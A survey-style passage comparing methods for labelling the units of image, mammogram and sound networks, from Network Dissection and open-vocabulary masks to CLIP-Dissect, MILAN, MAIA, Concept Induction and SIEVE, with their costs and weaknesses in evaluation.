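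The user still has to choose the number of concepts, usually by trying several. *CENDRe* (2026), which compares automatic methods on artificial data, reports 68.5 hours of graphics-card time for extracting concepts across all the settings tried, plus 30 hours of exploratory and repeated runs. Training all 603 networks in the study took only 40.6 hours. The networks appear to be small, and training a large one would probably take far longer than extracting its concepts. A published run time for one setting leaves out the search for that setting, so the extraction time is easy to underestimate.

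*Cluster Paths* (2025) also tried several numbers of concepts and patch sizes before running CRAFT on a classifier that recognises hair colour. CRAFT returned a list of concepts numbered by importance. The researchers had to look at the example images to find that the top concepts were mostly backgrounds, such as yellow walls.

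## Bird, mammogram and sound networks, for which no suitable masks exist

CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that researchers use to train species classifiers. Its labels give each bird's species and the colours, shapes and patterns of its parts, but they mark the position of each part with a single point rather than an outline. Network Dissection needs outlines, so it cannot use CUB to test whether a unit responds to curved bills or red breasts.

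In their 2025 paper on open-vocabulary compositional explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin tried three substitutes for the missing masks on a network trained on CUB. One was to use ADE20K's images, which have human-drawn masks. For the other two, they kept CUB's images and generated masks with a segmentation model, once with a fixed list of concepts and once with a list they wrote themselves.

(CUB is not entirely without masks. Somebody has published segmentations of its birds, and adding the species labels to these would give a mask for every species. La Rosa and Gilpin left them out because they wanted to test the case where no relevant masks exist.)

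### From a list of words to masks

The user starts by writing lists of concepts. For CUB, La Rosa and Gilpin wrote seven, covering species, colours, bird shapes, parts, coloured parts, and the shapes and patterns of parts. They added ADE20K's concepts as an eighth list so that labels could include backgrounds such as water. They took the bird terms from the categories in CUB's annotations, but the method did not use the annotations themselves.

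A segmentation model then processes every photograph once per list and labels each pixel with the best-fitting concept from that list. In a photograph of a blue jay, a pixel on the wing might get "blue jay" from the species list, "blue bird" from the colour list and "bird's wing" from the parts list. A program turns these labels into one yes/no mask per concept, and the formula search treats the masks like those made by people. La Rosa and Gilpin used beam search with MMESH, allowed up to three concepts per formula, and searched separately for each of five activation ranges.

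La Rosa and Gilpin's main segmentation model was CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary model that builds on an image-text model. Bau's group had already used a segmentation model to label units in 2020, but that model recognised only the concepts in its training data. For comparison, La Rosa and Gilpin updated the 2020 approach with formulas and a newer model, Mask2Former, trained on COCO.

### Model-drawn and human masks on the same images

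La Rosa and Gilpin first compared the methods on ADE20K, using 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.070 with human masks, 0.065 with the fixed list and 0.079 with CAT-Seg. For the weakest, all three were between 0.21 and 0.22. (The paper's main results repeat one row by mistake. For the middle range, the appendix gives 0.105 with CAT-Seg and 0.102 with human masks.)

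Similar scores do not mean the labels are equally correct, because each IoU measures overlap with the masks produced by the method being tested. La Rosa and Gilpin found that vertical tanks were often labeled "arcade machine". If a segmentation model makes this mistake consistently, a unit that responds to tanks will have a high IoU for "arcade machine".

The labels themselves differed more than the scores. For the strongest activations, the explanations from human masks and from CAT-Seg shared only 56% of their concepts. Some of the differences are harmless. One unit got "CD player" from the human masks and "video player" from CAT-Seg, which probably refer to the same devices. La Rosa and Gilpin put 12% of all concepts down to different levels of detail or inconsistent labelling, as with "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% involved concepts that often appear in the same images, and 19% involved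 concepts that seldom or never do. (These add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% that differ.)

So for roughly a fifth of the concepts, the two methods give different answers for what the unit responds to. The human masks are not necessarily right in these cases. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at some of the images and found patterns that were not on the concept list, so both methods had assigned a poor substitute.

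They also tested 50 units with each of six other sets of masks. In five sets, the mean IoU for the strongest activations was within 0.005 of the human-mask value when CAT-Seg made the masks. On Pascal VOC, it was 0.051 with CAT-Seg and 0.077 with human masks. Pascal VOC has labels for only 20 kinds of object, and the rest of each image is unlabelled. CAT-Seg has to assign every pixel a concept from the list, so it probably labelled walls and skies as one of the 20 objects. The fixed-list model, which used its own longer COCO list, scored 0.084.

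### Labels for the bird network

The bird network is a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in the layer studied. The table gives the results for its strongest activations, followed by average ratings from a survey. Raters scored, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of a label's concepts appeared in the active regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision), and helped tell the network's classes apart (relevance).

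| | Human masks, ADE20K images | Fixed list, CUB images | Open list, CUB images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Active area inside the label's mask | 14% | 67% | 19% |
| Label's mask that is active | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Alignment | 3.17 | 3.83 | 3.32 |
| Precision | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.27 |
| Relevance | 1.51 | 2.59 | 4.30 |

The borrowed images from ADE20K produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The "pool table" score is higher than any of the 30 on Network Dissection's project page, and the label is accurate in the narrow sense that the unit's active areas overlap with pool tables. The unit might, for example, respond to plain green backgrounds behind birds and so also to green cloth, or it may be left over from earlier training on general photographs. Either way, CUB has no pool tables, so the label does not help explain how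 the network recognises birds.

The program cannot detect this problem because it sets the activation ranges from the images it receives. Some pixels in ADE20K will always count as the unit's strongest activations, even if every bird photograph activates the unit more. Comparing the raw activations on the two sets of images would check for this with little computation.

The fixed list is too coarse for the strongest activations. COCO has the concept "bird" but no species or parts, so the labels for these activations mostly amount to "bird". That label covers 67% of the active area, but only 3% of the area it covers is active. It would describe a unit for red heads and a unit for striped wings equally well. COCO's concepts are specific enough for weak activations, which often cover water or sky. In the lowest activation range, the fixed list had a slightly higher IoU than the open one (0.388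 against 0.357).

With the open list, the user can also search one level of detail at a time. For one unit, La Rosa and Gilpin ran one search with only species, shapes and colours, and another with only parts. They found that the unit responds both to certain kinds of bird and to specific parts of them, which a single three-concept formula was too short to express.

The relevance rating of 4.30 mainly shows that the list of concepts suited the task, because the rating depends on the concept and the task, not on the unit. A list of bird species and plumage colours would probably get a high rating even if the program assigned its entries to units at random.

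Alignment is a better test of whether a label fits, and the fixed list scored higher on it. Raters also gave "bird" high precision ratings for images in which only heads or wings were active. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to give "bird" a low rating when every image shows one. For the human masks, raters saw images from ADE20K, so the alignment rating of 3.17 does not apply to bird photographs.

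The survey had 100 participants, three of whom La Rosa and Gilpin excluded for answering too fast. It covered 60 units per network, split among three methods and three questions, so each rating in the table seems to be based on only about seven units.

The IoU of 0.077 also depends on the segmentation model. With the same lists, four other open-vocabulary models reached 0.068, 0.060, 0.059 and 0.042, the last below the score with borrowed images. La Rosa and Gilpin had repeatedly refined the lists for CAT-Seg, so the other models might do better with lists refined for them. But a user with a new kind of data would also have to refine the lists, without knowing in advance which model works best.

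### What it costs to draw masks by model

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, CAT-Seg took about 25 minutes per list to draw the masks for CUB. At that rate, eight lists would take about 3.3 hours, but La Rosa and Gilpin report a total of about five hours. The fixed-list model took about 12 minutes because it processes the images only once. The other open-vocabulary models took between one and eight hours in total.

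The formula search took far longer, at four to five minutes per unit. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that the full CUB experiment with one segmentation model takes about eight days, so CAT-Seg's five hours are under 3% of the computing time. Outlining one bird by hand in each of 5,000 photographs would take about 110 hours at COCO's speed of 79 seconds per object. Outlining ten parts per bird at the same speed would take another 1,100 hours.

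Adding a concept also takes much less work than it would with human masks. One unit in the ResNet-18 had the label "trade name" on ADE20K, but its images suggested shops or shop windows, which aren't in ADE20K's list of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, had CAT-Seg redraw the masks for the extended list, and got a label with a higher IoU. With human masks, someone would have had to find and outline every shop window in the dataset.

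However, adding a concept to a list can change the masks of all the others on it, because each pixel goes to the concept that matches it best. In La Rosa and Gilpin's tests, this changed only the parts of formulas that exclude something, such as "AND NOT car". For the same reason, "animal" and "cat" should be on separate lists, or each pixel of a cat will go to only one of them. The lists also need catch-all entries such as "background" and "other", or pixels that match none of the concepts will end up in some concept's mask. How well these entries work depends on how the model was trained.

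Memory limits the length of the concept list. The model calculates a score for every concept at every pixel before it picks the best one, so 10,000 common English words and an image of 512 by 512 pixels would take about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per score. Splitting the words into shorter lists would avoid the problem, but each list requires another pass over the images and is more likely to leave out the right concept.

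The models also do badly on patterns. CAT-Seg and similar models learned to match regions with phrases such as "a photo of a tree", which sound unnatural when "striped" replaces "tree". La Rosa and Gilpin tried changing the phrases, but both the masks and the explanations got worse. This is a serious gap because patterns are among the concepts a researcher would most want to test on birds.

Open-vocabulary models also rely on human masks. OpenSeeD, which scored 0.042 on CUB, was trained on COCO, as was the fixed-list model. COCO's human-drawn outlines of objects in everyday photographs can help produce masks of birds, but they may be of little use for images that look nothing like photographs.

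### Mammograms: asking radiologists

Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, had experts name the units of four networks trained to detect breast cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). The experts were two radiologists and a medical physicist from the research team. A program used part of Network Dissection to find and highlight the image regions that activated each unit most, and the experts described what they saw.

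The group compared the names of 134 units with BI-RADS, radiologists' standard vocabulary for mammogram reports. Many units matched a BI-RADS term, such as masses with spiky edges, although the training labels recorded only whether an image patch contained cancer. Some units had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to a mixture of findings, such as masses and calcium deposits. The paper does not give the number of units in each group.

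The images came from DDSM, a collection of 2,500 breast examinations that includes outlines of lesions and keywords describing them. The outlines could have served as masks for some concepts, but not for healthy tissue. For example, one unit in VGG-16 responded to the chest muscle, and one in ResNet-152 responded to fatty breast tissue. A program with only lesion masks could not have named either unit correctly.

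Experts have too little time to name every unit. In a follow-up, *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied a ResNet-152 that classifies mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. They considered it infeasible to annotate all 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer. At two minutes per unit (a guess), one expert would need about 68 hours, and the names would not apply to another network.

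DeepMiner therefore chooses the units that matter most to the output. It calculates a unit's influence on a decision by multiplying its highest activation in the image by its weight for the chosen class. A unit with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 has an influence of 1.5, more than a unit with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1. DeepMiner selected the 20 units that were most often influential for each class, or 60 in total.

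These 60 units are only 3% of the layer, but they cover much of what affects the decisions. Among the eight most influential units for each test image, they make up 59% for normal tissue, 70% for benign findings and 76% for malignant ones. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at all 60, and at least one of them could name a medical phenomenon for 45. This criterion is lenient, since the two did not have to agree.

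DeepMiner uses the names to explain individual decisions. In one case, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, but the experts had associated the unit that most influenced this decision with calcified blood vessels, a benign finding. A doctor who saw that name might have doubted the classification.

To check the names on new images, the group compared the names with radiologists' reports and scored how similar the words were in meaning. The average score was 0.627 for the single most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. These numbers are hard to interpret without scores for mismatched reports. Most reports on breast lesions use the same few words, so a report on a different patient might score almost as high.

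### Mammograms: learning from reports

The more recent *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) takes its concepts from text that doctors write anyway. It labels the units of mammogram networks using Mammo-CLIP, an image-text model trained on mammograms and their accompanying reports. The training data of a general model such as CLIP probably included medical images only by accident, and no mammography reports.

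Avoiding masks also helps with breast density, which radiologists pay attention to. Density is a property of the tissue as a whole, so an outline cannot mark it usefully, but radiologists can mention it in a report.

The method still needs a lot of specialist data. One hospital system supplied 13,289 mammogram-report pairs, which are not public. A second collection had no reports, so a program wrote them from templates and the findings already recorded for each image. Two radiologists helped draw up a list of 763 concepts, about half of which concern mammography. The rest are ordinary words for materials, natural things, objects and colours, which make it possible to see whether a network's units match medical concepts at all.

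Salahuddin and colleagues found that networks trained on mammograms had more units with clinically relevant labels than networks trained on general images. Further training on a specific task increased the coverage of some concepts, such as benign calcifications, but could reduce the coverage of others, such as density. The first result may be partly circular, because one of the networks they studied is Mammo-CLIP's own image component, which was trained on the same reports as the model that labelled its units.

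Suitable masks do exist for some medical networks, because the networks are trained to draw them. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* applies Network Dissection to networks that outline tumours in brain scans, and looks for units that respond to one region, such as the swelling around a tumour or its dead tissue. The training data already includes masks of these regions. But these masks can only show how the network divides up the regions it was trained to outline, not whether it has learned anything else.

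### Sound networks: captions in place of masks

In a sound recording, the equivalent of a mask would be the start and end time of each sound. Existing programs that detect these times recognise few kinds of sound because their training datasets are small. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) gives this as one reason why methods for images do not transfer directly to audio. The shortage of data also limits models that match sounds with text, the audio counterparts of CLIP.

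AND (Audio Network Dissection) avoids the need for masks by turning the sounds into text. SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio, writes a description of every clip in the probing dataset. A program then scores how similar in meaning each description is to each concept, and picks the concept whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the clips. If a neuron is highly active for clips described as "a dog barks in a yard" and "a puppy yelps", and inactive for the rest, the program should pick "dog".

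AND can also describe a neuron in free text. A second language model, Llama 2, summarises what the descriptions of the five most activating clips have in common, and does the same for the five least activating ones. The program deletes any point that appears in both summaries, such as "no background noise", because such a point does not distinguish the clips that activate the neuron.

Wu and colleagues tested the concept labels on the output neurons of three networks trained to recognise the 50 kinds of sound in the ESC50 dataset. The correct label for each of these neurons is known. Two of the networks were versions of BEATs, which was first trained without human labels. The table compares AND's descriptions with a model that matches sounds and text directly, and with Llama 2's choice of a concept that fits the summary.

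| Network | Sounds classified correctly | Labels from descriptions | Labels from a sound-text model | Labels picked by Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95% | 100% | 96% | 72% |
| BEATs, all layers retrained | 90% | 76% | 74% | 52% |
| BEATs, only last layer trained | 85% | 58% | 46% | 16% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues tried five formulas for comparing similarities with activations and reported the best one for each method and network. For the descriptions, one formula gave 100% on AST but 74% and 46% on the two versions of BEATs, while another gave 2% on all three, which is no better than guessing. Nobody knows the right answers for hidden neurons, so a user cannot choose a formula for them by comparing scores.

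The group also evaluated 120 hidden neurons in AST. They first tried hiring raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the results were unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to describe what a set of sounds has in common. They then rated the labels themselves, which makes the ratings less convincing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the summaries averaged 3.49, the concept labels from descriptions 3.24, and those from the sound-text model 2.73.

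Labelling went wrong for one neuron, whose five most activating clips were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two recordings of clapping. Using the sound-text model gave the label "steam rushing", and using the descriptions gave "bell-ringers crucifying", an odd entry in the concept list. The summary correctly mentioned loud, clear sounds, but it also mentioned a frog, presumably because the creaking door was mistaken for one. It described all the clips as suitable for video games or films.

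Describing ESC50 took about 40 hours on an A6000 graphics card, because SALMONN could process only one clip at a time. The dataset has 2,000 five-second clips, so each took about 72 seconds. Like masks, the descriptions only have to be made once and work for any network. The summaries have to be rewritten for each network, which took about 12 hours for AST. AST has some 55,000 neurons, so each took less than a second, compared with four to five minutes per unit for the formula search on CUB.

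Wu and colleagues also removed the neurons associated with a sound, such as "water drops", and measured how much the network's score for that sound fell. If the labels pick out neurons that matter for the sound, its score should fall more than other sounds' scores. When they chose AST neurons by words extracted from the summaries, the score fell by an average of 10.7 for the target sound and 6.8 for the others, over all 50 sounds. When they chose neurons by the concept labels from descriptions, it fell by 7.2 for the target and 7.4 for the others. The second method had labelled every output neuron of AST correctly, but the hidden neurons it picked out for a sound did not, on average, matter more for that sound than for others.

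## CLIP-Dissect and written descriptions: image-text models in place of labels

Mammo-CLIP Dissect is a medical version of *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method that needs only unlabelled images and a list of words. The original uses ordinary photographs, and the image-text model CLIP estimates how well each word fits each photograph. The user can therefore take the photographs and the words from different sources.

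### From photographs and words to a label

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that each turn their input into a list of numbers. CLIP-Dissect encodes every probing image $x_i$ as $I_i$ and every word $t_j$ as $T_j$, then computes the inner product of each image-word pair, $P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$, which is high when the word fits the image. These values form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. The column for "dog" replaces the yes-or-no labels for "dog" that INVERT needs.

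The program then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each unit's activation map to get one number per image. It assigns each unit the word whose column best matches the unit's activations.

The choice of matching score matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested four on the output units of a ResNet-50, using ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the word list. Cosine similarity between the column and the activations found the right name for only 15.9% of the units, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. The best score, SoftWPMI, found it for 95.0%:

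$$s(t,k)=\sum_{x}\log\bigl(1-w_k(x)\,(1-p(t\mid x))\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t).$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability of word $t$ for image $x$, which the program computes by rescaling each row of the matrix to sum to 1. The weight $w_k(x)$ is 0.998 for the image that activates unit $k$ most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th image, and is 0 for all others. The last term, with $\lambda=1$, lowers the score of words like "photo" that fit the top images of nearly every unit in the layer.

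If the unit's top image shows a dog and "dog" has a probability of 0.5, the image adds log(0.501) ≈ −0.7 to the score of "dog". A probability of 0 would add log(0.002) ≈ −6.2 for the top image but only −3.5 for the image at rank 100, so mismatches count for more among the strongest responses. Without the weights, a single probability of 0 would add minus infinity and rule the word out.

### A billion similarities, computed once

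With 50,000 photographs and the 20,000 most common English words, CLIP has to produce 70,000 encodings. The program then computes 50,000 × 20,000 = 1 billion similarities, which take up 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. These similarities don't depend on the network under study, so the user can reuse them for every unit of every network. Adding a word requires only one more encoding and 50,000 more similarities.

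Each new network still has to process the 50,000 photographs. Scoring a unit then uses only its top 100 images, which gives 100 × 20,000 = 2 million probabilities. That is about a thousandth of the 1.9 billion labels that INVERT uses per unit when searching for three-concept formulas.

Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on five layers of a ResNet-50, using a Tesla P100 graphics card. The times per unit in the last column are the total times divided by 3,904, the number of units in the five layers.

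| Method | Total time | Time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | 0.06 s |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | 0.85 s |
| Network Dissection | over 4 hours | over 3.7 s |
| Compositional explanations | well over 14 hours | well over 13 s |

### How well the words fit

The 95% accuracy depended on a word list that contained every right answer and on photographs of the kind the network was trained on. With the same list, accuracy fell to 70.5% with Broden's images and 46.2% with the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100. Unlabelled images are easy to get, but the method needs ones similar to the network's training images.

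A user studying hidden units needs a broader word list than the class names. When Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 common words instead, the average similarity in meaning between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the true class names fell from 0.97 to 0.53, still well above Network Dissection (0.30) and MILAN (0.28). On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the output units correctly and Network Dissection 44%. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts, but only Network Dissection used its annotations.

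CLIP-Dissect can name things that don't appear in the probing images. CIFAR-100 has no dogs or birds, yet using its images the program found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a unit for little blue herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the unit and CLIP's encoding of "heron" both respond to something in those pictures. A method based on masks can't do this, because a concept that is missing from the images always has an IoU of 0. But a user can't check such a label by looking at the images.

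For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate how well the label matched the ten images that activate a unit most. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Words chosen at random averaged 2.61, so the workers were fairly lenient. The labels also describe only the strongest responses. Many images sampled from a unit's top 1% or 5% showed something only slightly related to the label.

Some errors come from ignoring location. A unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 got the label "zebra", though it probably responds to stripes, and another got "underwater" instead of "blue". The program completely missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds, because CLIP tends to match text to the object in the foreground. These mistakes matter if the user wants to know whether a network recognises zebras or only their stripes.

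### MILAN: learning from people's descriptions of units

One unit in a scene classifier responds to grass near animals but not to other grass, a pattern that no single word describes. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which describes units with phrases.

To train it, the group first collected descriptions from people. For each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, they found the 15 images that activated the unit most and highlighted the regions where it was active. Three crowd workers per unit then wrote down what the regions had in common, producing 60,000 descriptions. If each description took half a minute (a guess), the writing would have taken 500 hours, under 1% of the time that COCO's outlines took.

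The group then trained a captioning network to estimate $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to the set of regions $E$. A small language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that people would use the description for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),$$

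with $\lambda=0.2$. For example, "animals" might have a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 for units in general, which gives a score of −1.7. "Grass near animals" might be less likely for these regions, at 0.06, but very rare in general, at 0.0001. It would score −1.0 and win. SoftWPMI follows the same idea, but takes its probabilities from CLIP instead of from specially trained networks.

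MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's labels. On networks left out of the training data, MILAN's average BERTScore, a measure of similarity to the human descriptions, was 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. The comparison favours MILAN because it learned to write in the style of the people whose descriptions served as the standard.

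MILAN describes units less accurately in kinds of network it was not trained on. The similarity was about 0.5 for new units of an image generator whose other units were in the training data, but only 0.27 when MILAN was trained on image generators and tested on classifiers. It called brass instruments "noodle dishes", and it often gives vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns".

The 60,000 descriptions may be more useful than MILAN, the network trained on them. *DeViL* (2023) trained two other captioning models on the same descriptions, and both came slightly closer to the human wording than MILAN did (0.38 against 0.36).

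*CoSy* reports worse results for MILAN. It generates images from a description and measures how often they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. Across six networks, the average AUC was 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN, which is close to chance, and 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. MILAN scored lower partly because phrases like "white areas" are hard to turn into images.

### FALCON, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA

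Three later methods also produce richer descriptions, but without new human descriptions of units. The only human data they use is the data their helper models were trained on, mostly images and text from the web.

FALCON, which Kalibhat and colleagues published in 2023, takes its wording from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. It uses CLIP to match captions with the images that activate a unit most, and removes terms that also fit images that activate the unit weakly. It covers only units it has first selected as explainable, so it doesn't describe every unit in a layer. Comparing ten images with every caption would mean computing 4 billion similarities per unit, four times as many as CLIP-Dissect needs for its whole matrix, though a search index could avoid most of them. FALCON's descriptions scored close to chance when *CoSy* tested them on a ResNet18.

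Describe-and-Dissect, introduced by Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, takes its concepts from captions instead of a word list. It adds close-up crops to the probing images so that small details can stand out. A captioning model describes the images that activate a unit most, and a GPT language model condenses the captions into a few candidate concepts. An image generator then draws new pictures of each candidate, and the program chooses the candidate whose pictures activate the unit most strongly.

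The method needs no training, but generating images for each unit takes a lot of computing. If we guess five candidates per unit, ten pictures per candidate and two seconds per picture, one unit would take 100 seconds and a layer of 2,048 units about 57 hours. Units with different candidates need new pictures.

In MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent designs experiments. The agent is a language model that can also view images. In each round, it writes a short program, looks at the results and decides what to test next. According to the prompt for *AnyBottle*'s (2026) own version, the agent can retrieve a unit's top images, generate new images from text, edit existing images and measure how strongly the unit responds.

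The agent could settle the zebra question by generating images of a striped shirt and a zebra without stripes, then checking which one activates the unit. CLIP-Dissect can't do this because it only uses the photographs it receives.

MAIA is the most resource-intensive of these methods because it runs experiments. The version in *AnyBottle* tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. At 20 seconds per round (a guess), that is over eight minutes per unit and about 12 days for a layer of 2,048. The resources needed also depend on the model behind the agent. MAIA's original code used GPT-4 with image input, as *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) notes, while *AnyBottle* uses smaller models that run locally. An agent is probably best used on a few units that a less demanding method has already picked out.

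### Errors that come from the helper model

Like the segmentation model that labelled tanks as arcade machines, an image-text or language model can pass its own mistakes on to the explanation.

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) objects that CLIP and large language models are themselves black boxes, so using them to explain a network replaces one opaque system with another. *CoSy* makes a similar point when comparing CLIP-Dissect with INVERT, whose labels come directly from annotated images.

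The helper's opacity alone seems a fairly weak objection, because a user can test a label on the unit without knowing how the helper chose it. Shared training data is a bigger problem. For example, many web photographs of dumbbells also show an arm. If CLIP learned from such photographs, a picture of a bare arm may score fairly high for "dumbbell". A unit that responds to arms could then get the label "dumbbell", and a researcher looking for this kind of confusion would miss it.

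Oikarinen and Weng argue that users can replace CLIP with a better or more specialised model without changing the rest of the method, while improving Network Dissection or MILAN would require new human annotations. This argument is convincing where a suitable model exists, as Mammo-CLIP does for mammograms, but training Mammo-CLIP took thousands of specialist reports. For other unusual data, such as astronomical images, they warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work without a new model. Switching to a stronger image-text model also doesn't remove associations that are common to all web photographs.

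People make similar mistakes. The annotators who described the ResNet-152 unit for MILAN also wrote "underwater" instead of "blue". Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard, but their errors are less likely to match those of the network under study.

### Concept Induction: do labels still help?

Dalal and colleagues compared labels from CLIP-Dissect with those from Concept Induction, which uses annotated images and formal logic. They trained a ResNet50V2 to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "bathroom" and "street", and studied the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer near its output.

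For each neuron, Concept Induction divides the images into a positive set, with at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation, and a negative set, with at most 20%. It knows which objects appear in each image from ADE20K's annotations, but doesn't use their outlines. A program links the object names to an ontology, here a hierarchy of about 2 million concepts taken from Wikipedia. It then looks for a concept, or a combination such as "mountain AND bushes", that applies to the positive images and not to the negative ones. The score is

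$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{positives that match}+\text{negatives that do not}}{\text{all positives and negatives}}.$$

If "crosswalk" matches 18 of 20 positive images and 2 of 80 negative ones, its coverage is (18 + 78)/100 = 0.96. But a concept that matches no images would score 0.80. When negatives greatly outnumber positives, nearly any rare concept scores close to 1. This may be why "spatula AND nuts" had a coverage of 0.999 for one neuron, although only 2% of new images of spatulas and nuts activated it.

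GPT-4 provided a third set of labels. It received the object names for the positive images and for a sample of the negative ones, and had to describe how the two groups differed. Those names came from human annotation, so only CLIP-Dissect worked without it.

To test the labels, the group searched for each one on Google Images and ran up to 200 results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron. They then used held-out images to test whether the neuron responded more strongly to its own label than to the others.

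| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among them | Neurons that also passed the significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

(One of GPT-4's two failures looks like a typing error. The paper gives a p-value of 0.164 for a z-score of −2.4, which corresponds to about 0.016, a pass.)

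Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction did best, and it did produce the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 labelled more neurons successfully. GPT-4's labels were often broad scenes such as "living room", which it gave to four of the 27 neurons, while Concept Induction's were more specific. For neuron 1, Concept Induction returned "crosswalk", and 89% of crosswalk images activated the neuron, compared with 29% of images for other labels. GPT-4's "street scene" did about equally well (92% and 30%). CLIP-Dissect returned "restaurants", but restaurant images activated the neuron no more often than images for other labels did.

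The 80% criterion is weaker than it sounds, because almost any response seems to have counted as activation. The paper's tables define activation as at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the reported numbers only make sense if the threshold was about zero. Neuron 6 was "activated" by 52% of unrelated images, although their median activation was 0.1 and the images for its own label averaged 2.4. Some neurons respond a little to almost everything. Neuron 43 passed with the label "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway), but 85% of the images for other labels also activated it.

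Both methods that used annotations did better than CLIP-Dissect, which didn't, so labels seem to have helped. However, the set-up may have put CLIP-Dissect at a disadvantage. Concept Induction used 1,370 images. If CLIP-Dissect used the same ones, the top 100 images it weighs for each neuron made up 7% of the collection, whereas they would make up 0.2% of a collection of 50,000, so many of them would have been only weakly related to what the neuron responds to. In *CoSy*'s tests, which used 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect scored about as well as INVERT, which relies on labels.

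The group also trained classifiers to detect each suggested concept from the activations of the whole layer, much as TCAV does. Average accuracy was 92% for Concept Induction's concepts, 92% for CLIP-Dissect's and 88% for GPT-4's. Dalal and colleagues point out that Concept Induction's average rises to 96% if only its best 22 concepts are counted, the number that CLIP-Dissect produced, but this compares the best third of Concept Induction's list with all of CLIP-Dissect's.

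A follow-up, *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026), repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and another annotated collection of scenes, SUN2012. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those passed the significance test. The 32 neurons had 24 different labels, and six of them shared the label "snowy mountain". Concept Induction therefore works on more than one dataset and network. The follow-up didn't include CLIP-Dissect or GPT-4, so it adds no evidence on whether using annotated images is worth the work of annotating them.

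### Select, Hypothesize and Verify: testing a label before accepting it

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a method that tests its own labels and discards those that fail, and compares it with six earlier methods.

SIEVE first drops neurons without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times the median. For each remaining neuron, it crops the 20 most activating images to the active region and groups similar crops together, since one neuron may respond to several things. CLIP then picks the two best-fitting concepts for each group from a list.

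SIEVE verifies a concept by using an image generator to make pictures of it, then calculating the share that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing images. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, CLIP's candidate concepts included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the beard pictures passed the threshold, compared with 98% of the coat pictures, so SIEVE could reject "small round beards".

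The table shows the results for a ResNet-50. The middle column shows how close in meaning the output units' labels are to their true class names. The last column gives the average share of generated pictures that strongly activated hidden units. WWW is a recent method that also considers where a neuron is active and how much it contributes to the prediction.

| Method | Similarity to true name | Pictures that activate the unit |
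|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.33 | 45% |
| MILAN | 0.31 | 46% |
| FALCON | 0.22 | 46% |
| WWW | 0.45 | 50% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.44 | 51% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 | 58% |
| SIEVE | 0.45 | 86% |

SIEVE's large lead in the last column comes partly from how Ji and colleagues calculate the scores there. They average the scores for all concepts, discard every concept below that average, and average the rest. If four concepts score 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average is 60%. Discarding the last two raises it to 85%, though no description has improved. SIEVE also leaves out neurons without a clear preference, which are probably the hardest to describe.

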